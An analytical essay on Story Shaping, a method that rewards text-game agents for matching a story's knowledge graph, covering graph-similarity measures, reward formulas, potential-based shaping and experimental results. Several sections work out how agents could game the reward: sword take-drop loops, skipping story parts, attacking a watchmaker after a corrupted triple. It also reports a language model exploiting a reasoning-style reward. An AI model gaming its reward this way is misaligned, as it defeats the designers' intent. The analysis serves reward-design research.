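Let S be the set of triples in the story graph and W the set in the world graph. The match count at step t is

n = |(Wₜ \ Wₜ₋₁) ∩ S|

The backslash removes the triples that were already in the world graph, ∩ keeps those that are also in the story, and the vertical bars count what remains. If drinking coffee adds four triples and only (You, DRINK, coffee) is in the story, n is 1, regardless of the size of the two graphs.

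Coverage describes the whole world graph at one moment:

coverage = |S ∩ W| / |S|

Adding up the match counts and dividing by the size of the story graph would give the coverage if triples never left the world graph. But some do, such as the agent's old location when it moves. If the adventurer's story graph places him in the armoury, the dungeon and the meadow, the world graph can match only one of these locations at a time, so coverage never reaches 1 even if the agent performs perfectly. Each location still adds to the match count when the agent arrives there.

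Coverage has an advantage over the match count when the agent undoes part of the story. ChatGPT's graph of the fantasy map contains the triple (watch maker, is, alive). If a story graph also contained this triple and the agent killed the watchmaker, coverage would fall, but the match count would stay the same because it counts only additions.

### A worked example

Suppose a story produces four triples: (You, EAT, Pop-Tart), (You, have, keys), (You, TAKE, shower) and (You, have, coffee). The agent's world graph has twelve triples, including the first two from the story. The other ten include (You, have, wallet), (You, USE, shower) and (telephone, in, bedroom).

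Researchers usually compare graphs to grade software that extracts them from text. *Generating Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models* (2024) compares extracted graphs with a human-checked one. Precision is the share of extracted relationships that are correct, and recall is the share of correct relationships that the software found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. If the story graph is treated as the correct answer, recall equals coverage, and precision is the share of the world graph that also appears in the story graph.

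Jaccard similarity is the number of triples the two graphs share divided by the number of distinct triples across both. Graph edit distance is the number of changes needed to make the graphs identical. If each change adds or deletes one triple, the world graph needs ten deletions and two additions, so the distance is 12.

A raw distance is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the graphs. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) points out that one edit on a graph with two nodes is worse than two edits on a graph with twenty. It therefore uses a normalized distance, which is the raw distance divided by the maximum possible cost. If the maximum is the cost of deleting one graph and building the other from nothing, it is 16 edits here, and the normalized distance is 12/16.

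The table shows each measure before and after the agent explores and adds twenty triples that have nothing to do with the story.

| Measure | Calculation | 12 triples in the world graph | 32 triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared triples | | 2 | 2 |
| Coverage | shared ÷ story | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Precision | shared ÷ world | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 2 × shared ÷ (story + world) | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Jaccard | shared ÷ (story + world − shared) | 0.14 | 0.06 |
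| Edit distance | story + world − 2 × shared | 12 | 32 |
| Normalized edit distance | edit distance ÷ (story + world) | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Several of these measures contain the same information, because the normalized distance, calculated this way, is always 1 minus F1, and Jaccard and F1 always rank graphs in the same order. They are all quick to compute, since a program only has to look up triples in a list. A full edit distance, which also counts changes to nodes and labels, takes much more computation. In the paper on irradiated materials, the researchers reduced this computation by first converting their graphs to a format with fewer nodes and links.

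### Why exploring should cost nothing

From the second-to-last column to the last, the agent only looks around, so its progress through the story stays the same, but its F1 falls by more than half.

Suppose the exploration then succeeds, and the agent takes a shower and finds some coffee. Its world graph now has 34 triples, including all four from the story. Its F1 is 8/38, or 0.21, which is still lower than the 0.25 it had with only half the story done. An agent rewarded for a high F1 would do better to stay in the rooms it already knew, so this reward would counteract the exploration reward.

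A two-sided measure like F1 also gives higher scores to long stories. ChatGPT's graph of the fantasy map has 35 triples, including all eight that ChatGPT listed for the adventurer and the only one it listed for the bum. Coverage is therefore 1 for both, but F1 is 0.37 for the adventurer and 0.06 for the bum.

Precision makes sense when both graphs are supposed to describe the same thing completely. *EMERGE* (2025), a benchmark for updating knowledge graphs from new text, uses only recall-based measures because its reference lists are incomplete. A triple missing from the list may still be true, which makes precision and F1 unreliable. A story is also incomplete, because its writer leaves out most of the world on purpose, so a chair in the living room doesn't conflict with a story that never mentions one.

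*Guiding Neural Story Generation with Reader Models* takes the same one-sided approach, using a goal graph to steer a story-writing program. The graph outlines the entities and relations the finished story needs, and the program can add others.

### The whole story, plus a murder

The drawback of a one-sided measure is that it can't penalize the agent for what it adds. Suppose the agent playing the thief takes all the gold in its story and also kills the watchmaker. If the story graph doesn't mention the watchmaker, the agent's coverage is the same as if it had left him alone, even though few storytellers would call this the same story.

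F1 doesn't solve the problem. If the agent in the morning example finishes the story and then kills a neighbour, its graph gains (You, HIT, neighbour) and (neighbour, is, dead), and its F1 falls from 0.21 to 0.20. F1 would fall by the same amount if the agent noticed two chairs instead.

A narrower rule could apply precision only to the agent's actions. The chairs would then no longer lower the score. The murder still would, but so would taking off the watch before showering, which the game requires and the story leaves out. A program couldn't tell from the story graph whether an extra action is necessary, harmless or a crime. A separate list of forbidden triples would deal with murder more directly, but someone would have to write it.

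### The same pattern with different objects

All the measures so far depend on names. Smatch, a standard measure for graphs of sentence meaning, can also compare their structure. In these graphs, the nodes are placeholders such as x, and a separate triple records that x is, for example, a cat. As Opitz (2023), in *SMATCH++*, explains, Smatch searches for the pairing of nodes that makes the most triples identical:

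F = max over pairings m of |m(W) ∩ S|

m(W) is the world graph with each node renamed to match its partner in the story graph. Each node can have at most one partner. Smatch then calculates precision, recall and F1 from this best overlap.

Finding the best pairing is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large graph. Most programs use hill climbing, which starts with one pairing, tries every possible reassignment or swap, keeps the best one and repeats until no change improves the pairing. The result may not be the best pairing overall.

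Opitz compared the hill-climber with an exact solver on 1,371 pairs of graphs. The hill-climber took about 50 seconds and the exact solver took 98. Across six such comparisons, the hill-climber found over 99.8% of the possible matches. At the exact solver's speed, comparing two graphs at each of 100,000 training steps would take about two hours, which is practical. However, these graphs had only 15 placeholders on average, and a world graph may grow to have many more.

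The solver was much faster, at 11.7 seconds, when Opitz replaced placeholders with names wherever a name identified only one thing. Story Shaping uses names for everything, so it needs no search, but it has trouble when a game contains several things called gold.

Searching for a pairing can reveal that two graphs are alike even when their names differ. Suppose a story has (You, TAKE, sword), (sword, in, armoury), (You, TAKE, gold) and (gold, in, dungeon). In a space game, the agent takes a laser from a locker and ore from a mine. The two graphs share no triples, so coverage is 0. If the program ignores the names of objects and places, it can pair the sword with the laser, the armoury with the locker, and so on. All four triples then match, and a person would probably see the resemblance too.

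But a thief who takes gold bars from a manor and a sack of gold from the Sermon Hall also fits this pattern exactly, so a purely structural measure would reward the adventurer for stealing. In the morning example, such a measure could pair the missing coffee with the wallet and raise coverage to 0.75.

Smatch itself limits such mistakes by also counting the triples that hold the names, so it treats synonyms as mismatches. *Weisfeiler-Leman in the BAMBOO* (Opitz, Daza and Frank, 2021) gives an example with two sentences that have very similar meanings. Smatch pairs "kitten" with "cat" and "drink" with "slurp" but finds only one matching triple, the one that links the animal to the drinking.

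### Giving credit for near matches

According to *AMR Normalization for Fairer Evaluation* (2019), Smatch gives credit only when the relation and the value are both correct. The match count in Story Shaping also gives no partial credit.

Soft matching gives credit for triples that are close enough. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *GenRES*, turn each triple into a vector and calculate

soft coverage = share of story triples s for which some world triple w has cos(s, w) ≥ φ

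This formula was written for grading extracted graphs, with the threshold φ set at 0.95. In the morning example, (You, USE, shower) might be close enough to (You, TAKE, shower) to raise coverage to 0.75. The program would need 4 × 12 = 48 comparisons, which is very little computation. *Can LLMs be Good Graph Judge for Knowledge Graph Construction?* (2024) describes another version, G-BERTScore, which treats each triple as a short sentence and scores how similar the sentences are.

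Exact matching can fail completely when the wording of the triples isn't fixed in advance. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract triples freely from newspaper text. Exact precision, recall and F1 were all zero, but soft recall was 53.4%, and the text supported 84.0% of the triples according to an automatic check. GPT-3.5 also did the checking, so the 84.0% may be too high. Jiang and colleagues also asked people to compare the output of several models on 100 samples, and the rankings mostly agreed with those from their own set of scores, which includes soft recall.

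This is a good reason to avoid exact matching on freely worded triples, but weaker evidence against Story Shaping's count, because the story and the game can use the same fixed names. Soft matching also carries the same risk of false matches as Quixote, the older bank-robbery system, did at its loosest threshold.

### Agreement with people, and the problem of equal weights

Opitz and colleagues tested a wider range of measures against human judgement. They converted pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity into graphs, then calculated how well each measure's scores correlated with the ratings. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement. In a harder test, they swapped roles in some graphs, so that a graph of "The tiger bites the snake" now meant "The snake bites the tiger", and checked whether each measure distinguished the altered pairs from real paraphrases. The table shows results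 for one of their three collections.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation in the role-swap test |
|---|---|---|
| SemBleu, using node names only | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Smatch | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| S²Match (Smatch with soft matching of names) | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| WWLK with learned weights | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Comparing only the names in two graphs works surprisingly well on ordinary sentences, since sentences about the same things often have similar meanings, but it doesn't capture who did what to whom. Even the fuller versions of SemBleu can miss this. *AMR Similarity Metrics from Principles* (2020) gives an example in which SemBleu treats two graphs with different role assignments as equivalent. Story Shaping's match count would reflect the difference.

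WWLK gives each node a vector that includes information about its neighbours, then calculates the least work needed to turn one graph's vectors into the other's. Opitz and colleagues used human ratings to learn how much weight to give each type of relation. With random weights, the correlation in the role-swap test was only 0.14, so some relations evidently matter much more than others.

Story Shaping gives every triple the same weight. Suppose a story about buying medicine produces nine triples about streets, shops and shelves, and one for paying the pharmacist. An agent that matches the nine but steals the medicine has a coverage of 0.9, which is higher than the 0.5 of an agent that pays but matches only four of the nine.

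The way a program divides facts into triples also affects their weight. "I drink coffee in the kitchen" produces two triples, so it counts twice as much as taking a shower, which produces one. Opitz found a related effect in Smatch. Graphs rewritten to divide some relations into several triples scored only 73.9 out of 100 against the correct originals, even though they had exactly the same meaning.

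Simple rules for choosing weights may not help. One variant of Smatch gives more weight to triples near the root of the graph, where the main point of a sentence is supposed to be. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.53, lower than ordinary Smatch's. Opitz and colleagues cite two sentences about clashes with riot police, one in Cairo and one in Kiev. People rated them as very different, mostly because of names far from the root.

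Learning weights from ratings worked better, but it took thousands of rated sentence pairs, while a storyteller provides one story. Asking the storyteller which triples matter most would probably be easier. The ratings are also only indirect evidence for Story Shaping, because they compare one sentence with another. To test coverage directly, people would have to judge how faithfully a game session follows a story.

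### Similarity measures as rewards

Graph comparisons have served as rewards in other areas. Opitz and colleagues mention earlier work that used them to train software that turns sentences into graphs. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, used a form of coverage to train a language model on medical questions. The model earned reward for the share of the words in a reference chain of facts that also appeared in its reasoning. Kansal and Jha added a bonus for mentioning at least two of these words, to discourage trivial matches, and a penalty for repetition.

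Kansal and Jha also tried a reward based on Jaccard similarity, but it worked less well. This doesn't cleanly compare one-sided and two-sided measures, because the Jaccard reward compared the model's text with an expert explanation instead of the chain of facts. Their coverage measure also counts only the words for entities, so a model could name the right disease and drug, get the relation between them wrong and still receive full credit.

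Story Shaping uses the one-sided match count, and Peng and colleagues report no trials with F1, Jaccard, edit distance, Smatch or soft matching. Quixote, which also learns from stories, used soft matching in its reward, but not to compare two graphs.

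## From shared triples to reward

Premise 5, that raising the overlap means acting as the storyteller intended, also depends on how much reward a shared triple brings and on what other actions would earn the agent as much.

### The reward formula

At every step the agent receives

r′ = r + α × rₛ + β × rₑ

Here r is the game's own score for that step, which is 0 until the agent wins. The match reward is rₛ, the exploration reward is rₑ, and the constants α and β set how much each reward counts.

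The match reward is

rₛ = n × ρ

where n is the match count, the number of newly shared triples, and ρ is a positive payment for each one. The formula multiplies ρ by α, so only their product affects the agent. In the examples below, x stands for that product, which is the full payment for one matching triple.

Peng and colleagues write the exploration reward as

rₑ = Δ(G_global − Gₜ)

Gₜ is the agent's world graph at step t, and G_global is the set of all triples the graph contained before that step. The formula comes from Ammanabrolu and colleagues, who explain that the minus sign means set difference. Neither paper defines Δ, which presumably counts the triples.

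As written, the formula is backwards. The set difference G_global − Gₜ contains the triples that the agent used to have and has lost, so the agent would earn reward for forgetting. Both papers describe a reward for learning something new, which would be Gₜ − G_global.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues keep G_global across all the games the agent plays, so finding a room again in a later game earns no exploration reward. The match reward has to be available in every game, or the agent would have a reason to shower only once during training. Suppose drinking coffee adds four triples, one of which is in the story. The agent receives x + 4β the first time, but only x if it does the same in its next game. The exploration reward therefore shrinks as training goes on, and the trained agent's choices depend mostly on the game's score and the match reward.

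The preprint of *Story Shaping* gives the discount factor and several neural network settings, but no values for α, β or ρ. This is a serious gap because these values determine whether the agent earns more reward by following the story than by ignoring it.

The older agent had a safeguard here. Ammanabrolu and colleagues multiplied the exploration reward by

(game reward + ε) / maximum score

where ε is a small number, so that exploring would not drown out the game's own rewards. Story Shaping could hardly have used the same factor. Its training games give no score until the win, so the factor would stay close to zero all morning and the shower would earn almost nothing. Without it, though, nothing in the formula keeps the match rewards in proportion to the win.

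### What a detour has to pay

The following example uses the published discount factor of 0.9 and the 5 points for winning. Its two routes are about as long as the ones the trained agents took in *9:05*. The first action's reward counts in full, so a reward at step k is multiplied by 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. Discounting the first action too would reduce every amount by a tenth without changing the comparisons.

An agent that goes straight to work wins at step 7, which is worth 5 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 2.66. An agent that eats at step 4 and showers at step 8 wins at step 16, which is worth 5 × 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 1.03. The detour costs 1.63. If each act matches one triple, the match rewards are worth

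x × (0.9³ + 0.9⁷) ≈ 1.21x

so the whole detour pays only if x is more than about 1.35. That is over a quarter of the reward for winning.

A reward just above 1.35 still might not be enough, because the agent can choose to follow only part of the story. Suppose that on a third route the agent eats breakfast but doesn't shower, and wins at step 11. The table shows each route's value at the start.

| Payment per match (x) | Straight to work | Breakfast only | Breakfast and shower |
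|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | **2.66** | 2.47 | 2.24 |
| 1.4 | 2.66 | **2.76** | 2.72 |
| 2.0 | 2.66 | 3.20 | **3.44** |

At 1.4, the best plan is to eat and go to work without showering. Showering becomes worthwhile only above about 1.49. This threshold is higher than the one for breakfast because the shower comes later and delays the win further, not because the storyteller asked for it less strongly.

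Adding a triple that every route satisfies can make the agent more likely to skip the middle of the story. The story of the "refined man" ends with him leaving home. Suppose the story graph here also contained (You, LEAVE, home), and the agent matched it one step before winning. It would collect this reward at step 6 on the direct route and at step 15 on the long route. The reward needed to make the full detour better than the direct route would then rise from 1.35 to about 1.9.

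Setting x high, the obvious answer, risks making unwanted behavior worthwhile for the agent. It doesn't stop the agent from winning if each match is rewarded only once per game, since the 5 points are still there after the agent has collected the other rewards.

### A reward that leaves the best route alone

Designers have long added extra rewards to help agents learn, a practice called reward shaping, and have long found that agents exploit them. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward. They showed that one form never changes which policy is best:

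F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is the potential, a function that assigns a number to every state. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the agent gains reward if the potential rises and loses reward if it falls.

The proof is short if one adds up the discounted shaping rewards over a whole game with T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This is called telescoping. If the potential is 0 when the game ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term is the same for every route from the same start, so the ranking of those routes doesn't change.

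Suppose the potential were the number of triples that the two graphs share. The table shows the long morning under this potential.

| Steps | What the agent does | Shaping reward at each step | Total value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Gets up and walks to the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Eats | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 5–7 | Walks to the bathroom | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.18 |
| 8 | Showers | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.38 |
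| 9–15 | Gets ready and leaves | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.45 |
| 16 | Arrives at work, and the potential returns to 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −0.41 |

The last column adds up to 0. The agent receives reward for eating and showering, then loses all of it, partly in small amounts while the triples stay matched and partly in one lump at the end. The direct route also gets 0 from the shaping, so it is still worth 2.66, compared with 1.03 for the route with eating and showering. Raising the potential to 100 per triple would not change these values.

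Without the rule about the end of the game, the potential would stay at 2 after the win, and the long route would keep a bonus worth about 0.37 at the start. A potential of more than about 4.4 per triple would then make the long route better.

Potential-based shaping would therefore leave the best policy for *9:05* unchanged. It could help the agent learn the way to work sooner, but the best policy would still skip breakfast. Story Shaping is meant to change the best policy, and it can because the agent keeps the reward for each match.

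Story Shaping gives up this guarantee. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also safe, but it adds no information. In Story Shaping, the storyteller often wants a policy that is worse by the game's score. But no theorem guarantees that the change is limited to the acts the storyteller had in mind, so premise 5 has to be checked case by case.

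### Collecting rewards without following the story

#### In and out of the armoury

Suppose the adventurer's story graph contains (you, have, sword). The agent takes the sword and earns x. If it drops the sword, the program may delete the triple from the world graph, and if it picks the sword up again, the program adds the triple a second time.

Peng and colleagues don't make clear whether a triple that leaves the graph and later returns earns a second reward. They reward each "newly discovered" triple, which suggests that only the first time counts. But they also write that they count only "new edges added during the current round of the game" (edges are triples). In their example, the agent drinks coffee in the kitchen and earns nothing for (You, in, kitchen), which was already in the graph. "Round" therefore seems to mean a single turn. If so, a triple is new whenever it was missing one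 turn earlier.

If the agent earns x each time it takes the sword, repeatedly taking and dropping it can be worth more than finishing the game. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning x every second step forever is worth x / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.26x. On the map that ChatGPT received, the armoury is four moves from the Meadow, where the game ends, so taking the sword once and leaving is worth x + 5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ x + 3.28. The loop is better when x exceeds about 0.77. A limit of 50 steps per game hardly changes this, because rewards that far away are discounted to almost nothing.

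Locations would be even easier to exploit, because Q\*BERT's graph replaces the player's location after every move. An agent could match (You, in, kitchen) repeatedly by walking in and out of the kitchen.

To prevent reward loops, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, from the same research group, compared new triples with everything the agent had ever known. The published formula for the match reward includes no such memory, although the code may. The trained agents nearly always finished their games, so either repeated matches earned nothing or the loops were too small or too hard to find.

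A list of the matches already rewarded in the current game would stop the agent from earning more reward by repeatedly taking and dropping the same object. Potential-based shaping also prevents this, by subtracting reward when a match is lost. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the sword would earn 0.9x. Dropping it one step later would lose x, which discounts to 0.9x at the moment of taking, so the two cancel.

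#### Near rewards and far ones

Rewards near the start can also keep the agent from going further, even without a loop. The adventurer needs three moves to reach the armoury, where it can take four objects from the story. The other four are in the dungeon, three moves further on. By the same arithmetic, with one match for each object taken, the trip to the armoury is worthwhile if x is above about 0.61, but going on to the dungeon is worthwhile only if x is above about 0.68. Between those values, the best policy is to take the sword, shield, armour and bow from the armoury and go home without visiting the dungeon.

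That range is narrow, and learning adds a second obstacle. The agent has to find the dungeon's rewards by chance before it can prefer them, and an agent whose routine already earns reward tries fewer new things. Training includes a term that keeps the agent's choices somewhat random, which Peng and colleagues describe as a guard against settling on one course too soon. The exploration reward also helps, at least while the dungeon is still new.

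#### Cheap mistakes and expensive wishes

A wrong triple causes the most trouble when the agent can match it without leaving its route. Suppose a thief's story includes taking the gold bars and the sentence "I did not hit the watchmaker", and the program drops the "not". The shortest route to the Meadow takes five moves and passes through the Sermon Hall, where the watchmaker stands. Hitting him adds one command, which lowers the value of the win from 3.28 to 2.95, but earns the match reward x at step 2. The agent does better by hitting him if x is more than about 0.36.

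The gold bars are in the Hillside Manor, apparently two moves away in another direction. Fetching them delays the win by five steps, so on their own they are worth the trip only if x is more than about 1.66. That is more than four times the reward needed to make the thief attack the watchmaker.

Adjusting x can't solve this, because every triple carries the same reward. A separate weight for each triple would help only if someone knew which triples were wrong, and that person could delete them instead.

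#### Facts that were true already

The agent can also earn match rewards for facts that it merely notices, such as the sword being in the armoury.

One possible remedy, inferred here and not part of the method, is to delete from the story graph every triple that is already true when the game begins. The designers know the true starting state even though the agent doesn't. This would remove (sword, in, Armory) but keep (you, have, sword). It would also keep (watchmaker, is, dead), which the group's later rule of keeping only triples about "you" would discard.

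### What happens when the graph is wrong

Peng and colleagues never trained an agent on a deliberately damaged story graph. The closest evidence comes from *The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, 2026), which used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent sees only the squares around it. In the main task, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it earns reward only at the end.

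The agent also had a knowledge graph with facts such as (key, opens, door). Syed compared three ways of using it. One added features to what the agent observes, and these made little difference. Another was a hard mask, which forbids an action such as picking something up unless the graph supports it. The third was potential-based shaping with

Φ = 1 for carrying the key + 2 for an open door in view + 1 for the goal in view

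scaled by 0.5 and set to 0 at the end of each attempt. Each part counts only if the graph contains the fact behind it.

Syed measured the area under the learning curve, which is higher the sooner an agent learns. Over 30 training runs each, the average was 0.39 without a graph and 0.65 with shaping. Shaping also raised the number of runs that ended with a solution from 21 to 29. To check that the graph's content was responsible, Syed shuffled its triples so that the same number of triples linked the wrong things. The area fell from 0.65 to 0.45 for shaping and from 0.69 to 0.34 for the mask, so the benefit came from correct information about what opens what, not just from extra rewards.

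A second experiment, with 15 runs per condition, varied how many of the three essential facts the graph contained. Syed corrupted a fact by replacing its object with a random one, giving triples such as (key, opens, green). Without any graph, the area was again 0.39.

| Essential facts in the graph | Shaping | Hard mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| One, correct | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Two, correct | 0.52 | 0.34 |
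| Three, correct | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Three, corrupted | 0.42 | 0.00 |

With corrupted facts, the shaped agent did about as well as one with no graph, while the masked agent couldn't solve the task. Syed found that the mask built from corrupted facts blocked 81.6% of the chances to pick up the key or open the door. A softer mask, which discourages actions without forbidding them, did better with incomplete knowledge and worse with a perfect graph. This is some reason to be cautious about the object mask in Story Shaping, although that mask is built from what the agent has seen, not from prior knowledge.

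#### Why the reassurance does not carry over

A wrong story graph can do harm even if it affects only rewards. Syed explains why such errors would be harmless by citing the 1999 theorem, which doesn't cover the match reward. Under potential-based shaping, an agent that hits the watchmaker because of a wrong triple loses the reward for it before the game ends. The agent keeps the match reward, so hitting him can remain part of the best policy however long training lasts.

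Syed doesn't discuss a second difference. In MiniGrid, a person wrote the three parts of the potential, and the graph only switches them on or off. If the graph contains (key, opens, green), the agent loses the reward for an open door but doesn't earn reward for finding green things. An agent with a fully corrupted graph is therefore close to one with no shaping, so we would expect similar results from both. In Story Shaping, a wrong triple becomes a new target. The MiniGrid experiment shows what happens when knowledge is missing, but it shows little about what happens when an agent earns reward for the wrong act.

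Even potential-based shaping can do harm in practice. The theorem is about which policy is best, but an agent may still fail to find that policy. Syed repeated the test with a simpler learner that stores its estimates in a table. With the same shaping and a correct graph, the share of solved tasks dropped from 37% to 3%, and none of the shaping strengths Syed tried helped this learner. The theorem also assumes that the potential depends on the full state of the world, whereas Syed's depends on what the agent can see. A potential based on an agent's world graph would have the same weakness.

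The benefits also depend on the graph containing the right facts. Syed tried the method on hospital records of sepsis treatment, with a graph of 736 medical relations, and found no measurable effect. Two of the five medical concepts the shaping relied on had no relations in the graph. A long story can fail in the same way if none of its triples concerns the actions that matter.

### Graph rewards for language models

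Two projects from 2026 use graphs to reward language models, and both had to balance such a reward against success at the task. One is by Kansal and Jha, whose reward for multiple-choice medical questions counts words from a reference chain of facts:

chain reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two of the words appear

with a maximum of 1.5 and a reduction for repetition. A correct answer earned 0.1 and a wrong one cost 1. By this formula, a model that mentions every word in the chain and then picks the wrong answer receives 0.5, while a model that picks the right answer without any of the words receives 0.1. A large reward for the method can outweigh the result here too, although in practice a model that mentions the right facts will often find the right answer.

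The table shows their results for a model with 8 billion parameters. All but the first row add reinforcement learning to ordinary training on examples.

| What earned reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (training on examples only) | 70.86% |
| The chain | 79.29% |
| A correct answer, with no penalty for a wrong one | 79.46% |
| The chain and a correct answer, with no penalty | 68.03% |
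| A correct answer, with a penalty for a wrong one | 79.54% |
| The chain and a correct answer, with a penalty | 82.20% |

The fourth row suggests a risk for Story Shaping, which also adds a graph reward to a reward for success without a penalty for failure. The two rewards each worked well alone, but together they did worse than no reinforcement learning. Kansal and Jha attribute this to instability. They report one result for each combination, so chance may have played a part, but the result shows why the missing values of α and ρ matter.

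Kansal and Jha prefer the chain reward to the one based on Jaccard similarity. They argue that the Jaccard reward taught the model to imitate the style of the expert explanation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, whereas the chain contains only the facts needed for the answer. This is plausible, since a long explanation includes many words that have nothing to do with the medicine.

Their figures support the preference less clearly. Without the earlier training on examples, the Jaccard reward did slightly better with 5,000 questions (68.03% against 67.51%) and with 10,000 (65.74% against 64.24%). The chain reward did better only with all 24,660 (68.41% against 65.77%). After training on examples, they tested the Jaccard reward only in a mixture of all their rewards, which reached 55.21%. That mixture included a reward for orderly-looking reasoning, and the model learned to exploit it.

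*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a different type of graph. Its language-model agents attempt the same household or shopping task several times, and a program joins the attempts into one graph wherever they pass through the same situation. Each situation from which some attempt succeeded gets a potential that shrinks with its distance from success. With a factor of 0.9, the potential is 1 at success, 0.9 one step before it and 0.81 two steps before it. Each action earns the potential after it minus the potential before it. A useful action in a failed attempt can therefore still earn reward if another attempt succeeded from the situation it led to.

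These action rewards also telescope. Without discounting, they sum to the final potential minus the initial one, so a successful attempt always earns more in total than a failed attempt from the same start. In simulated household tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 75.5% of the time when it learned from both the action rewards and the final outcome. It succeeded 59.4% of the time with the outcome alone and 7.0% with the action rewards alone, below the 13.5% it managed before training.

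RewardFlow doesn't need a story or a list of facts, because it learns from the agent's own successes which situations are promising. For the same reason, it can't teach the agent to succeed in a particular way. Its potentials measure only the distance to the goal, so in *9:05* an agent that detoured to the kitchen would lose reward for moving further from work.

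## What the experiments found

Peng and colleagues don't report how much reward an agent gets for a match, so nobody can calculate in advance whether following a story is worthwhile for the agent. The behaviour of their trained agents gives an indirect answer. They compared agents with and without a story in everyday tasks, asked people to recognise characters in a fantasy game, and then tried stories written by ChatGPT. They released a preprint in January 2023 and published the paper that October in the proceedings of a conference on AI in interactive entertainment.

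### Everyday tasks

In *9:05* the agent has to get to work, in the shopping game it has to buy clothes at a mall, and in the doctor game it has to obtain medicine for a cold. For each game, Peng and colleagues trained one Q\*BERT agent with a human-written story and one without. Each agent then played 20 test games with different random seeds. A game ended after 50 steps if the agent hadn't won.

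The test games also gave a "commonsense score" of 2 points for each of a few optional acts, such as taking a shower.

| Game | Agent | Games won | Average steps | Average commonsense score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | With story | 100% | 16.30 | 3.90 | 4 |
| *9:05* | Without | 100% | 7.25 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Shopping | With story | 100% | 12.35 | 3.70 | 4 |
| Shopping | Without | 100% | 6.30 | 0.90 | 4 |
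| Doctor | With story | 95% | 19.15 | 6.70 | 8 |
| Doctor | Without | 95% | 14.30 | 0.70 | 8 |

If each act scores once per game, we can convert these averages to counts. Over its 20 games of *9:05*, the agent with the story performed 39 of the 40 possible acts, and the agent without one performed 4. The counts were 37 and 9 out of 40 in the shopping game, and 67 and 7 out of 80 in the doctor game.

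These differences are large, and the agents with stories won just as often. The differences also show roughly how large the reward for a match must have been. With the published discount factor and routes about this long, eating and showering is the best plan in *9:05* only if each act earns about 1.5 points or more, nearly a third of the reward for winning. The agent nearly always did both, so the actual reward for each was probably at least that high.

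The 20 seeds varied the test games but not the training. By their description, Peng and colleagues trained only two agents per game, so each comparison is between two training runs. Results can vary widely between runs, as they did in the grid world that Syed used. The gaps in the table are too wide to come from luck in the test games, and all three are in the same direction, but the table can't show how often training with a story would succeed.

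### What the commonsense score measures

The main text of *Story Shaping* defines the commonsense score as the total intrinsic reward collected in a test game, but the appendix describes it as points that the researchers assigned by hand. The highest possible scores in the table fit the appendix's description.

| Game | Acts worth 2 points each | What the exemplar story mentions |
|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | Eating the Pop-Tart, using the shower | A Pop-Tart breakfast and a shower |
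| Shopping | Applying the coupon, trying on the clothes | Obtaining a coupon and trying on the clothes |
| Doctor | Drinking water, using the shower, seeing the doctor, having the prescription | All four |

All the scored acts come from the exemplar story, so the score measures whether the agent followed that story. This is worth testing because the story could have failed to affect the agent at any step between its text and the reward. But the score isn't an independent test of common sense. Peng and colleagues list changing clothes among the sensible things to do in *9:05*, yet it earns no points. An agent that put on clean clothes but skipped breakfast would score lower than one that ate, showered and went to work in muddy trousers.

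The shopping result is slightly better than a literal reading of the story would predict. The narrator needs to obtain a coupon, but the score requires the agent to apply it. The agent must have applied the coupon in at least 17 of the 20 games, even if it tried on the clothes in all of them. Perhaps the story graph contained a triple for using the coupon, although the text only implies that step, or perhaps using the coupon is an easy next step in the game once the agent has it.

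In the doctor game, the agent with the story missed 13 acts, at most four of them in the one game it lost. Peng and colleagues don't break the score down by act, so it is unclear whether the agent skipped the hot water, which hardly matters, or bought medicine without seeing a doctor.

### What people preferred

Human ratings are better evidence of common sense because the raters judged the agents' actions without the scoring list. Peng and colleagues recruited 30 people online. Participants had to be native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and most were unfamiliar with text games. They read a game's goal and two transcripts, one from each agent, then chose which showed more common sense and which made it easier to understand why the agent acted as it did. The researchers discarded responses that did not explain these choices in detail.

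| Game | Question | With story | Without | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | Common sense | 63.63% | 9.09% | 27.27% |
| Shopping | Common sense | 66.67% | 8.33% | 25.00% |
| Doctor | Common sense | 53.85% | 23.08% | 23.08% |
| *9:05* | Understanding | 36.36% | 45.45% | 18.18% |
| Shopping | Understanding | 41.67% | 33.33% | 25.00% |
| Doctor | Understanding | 46.15% | 38.46% | 15.38% |

The percentages are consistent with 11 raters for *9:05*, 12 for shopping and 13 for the doctor game. If those counts are right, the preference for common sense in *9:05* was seven raters to one, with three ties, and in the doctor game it was seven to three.

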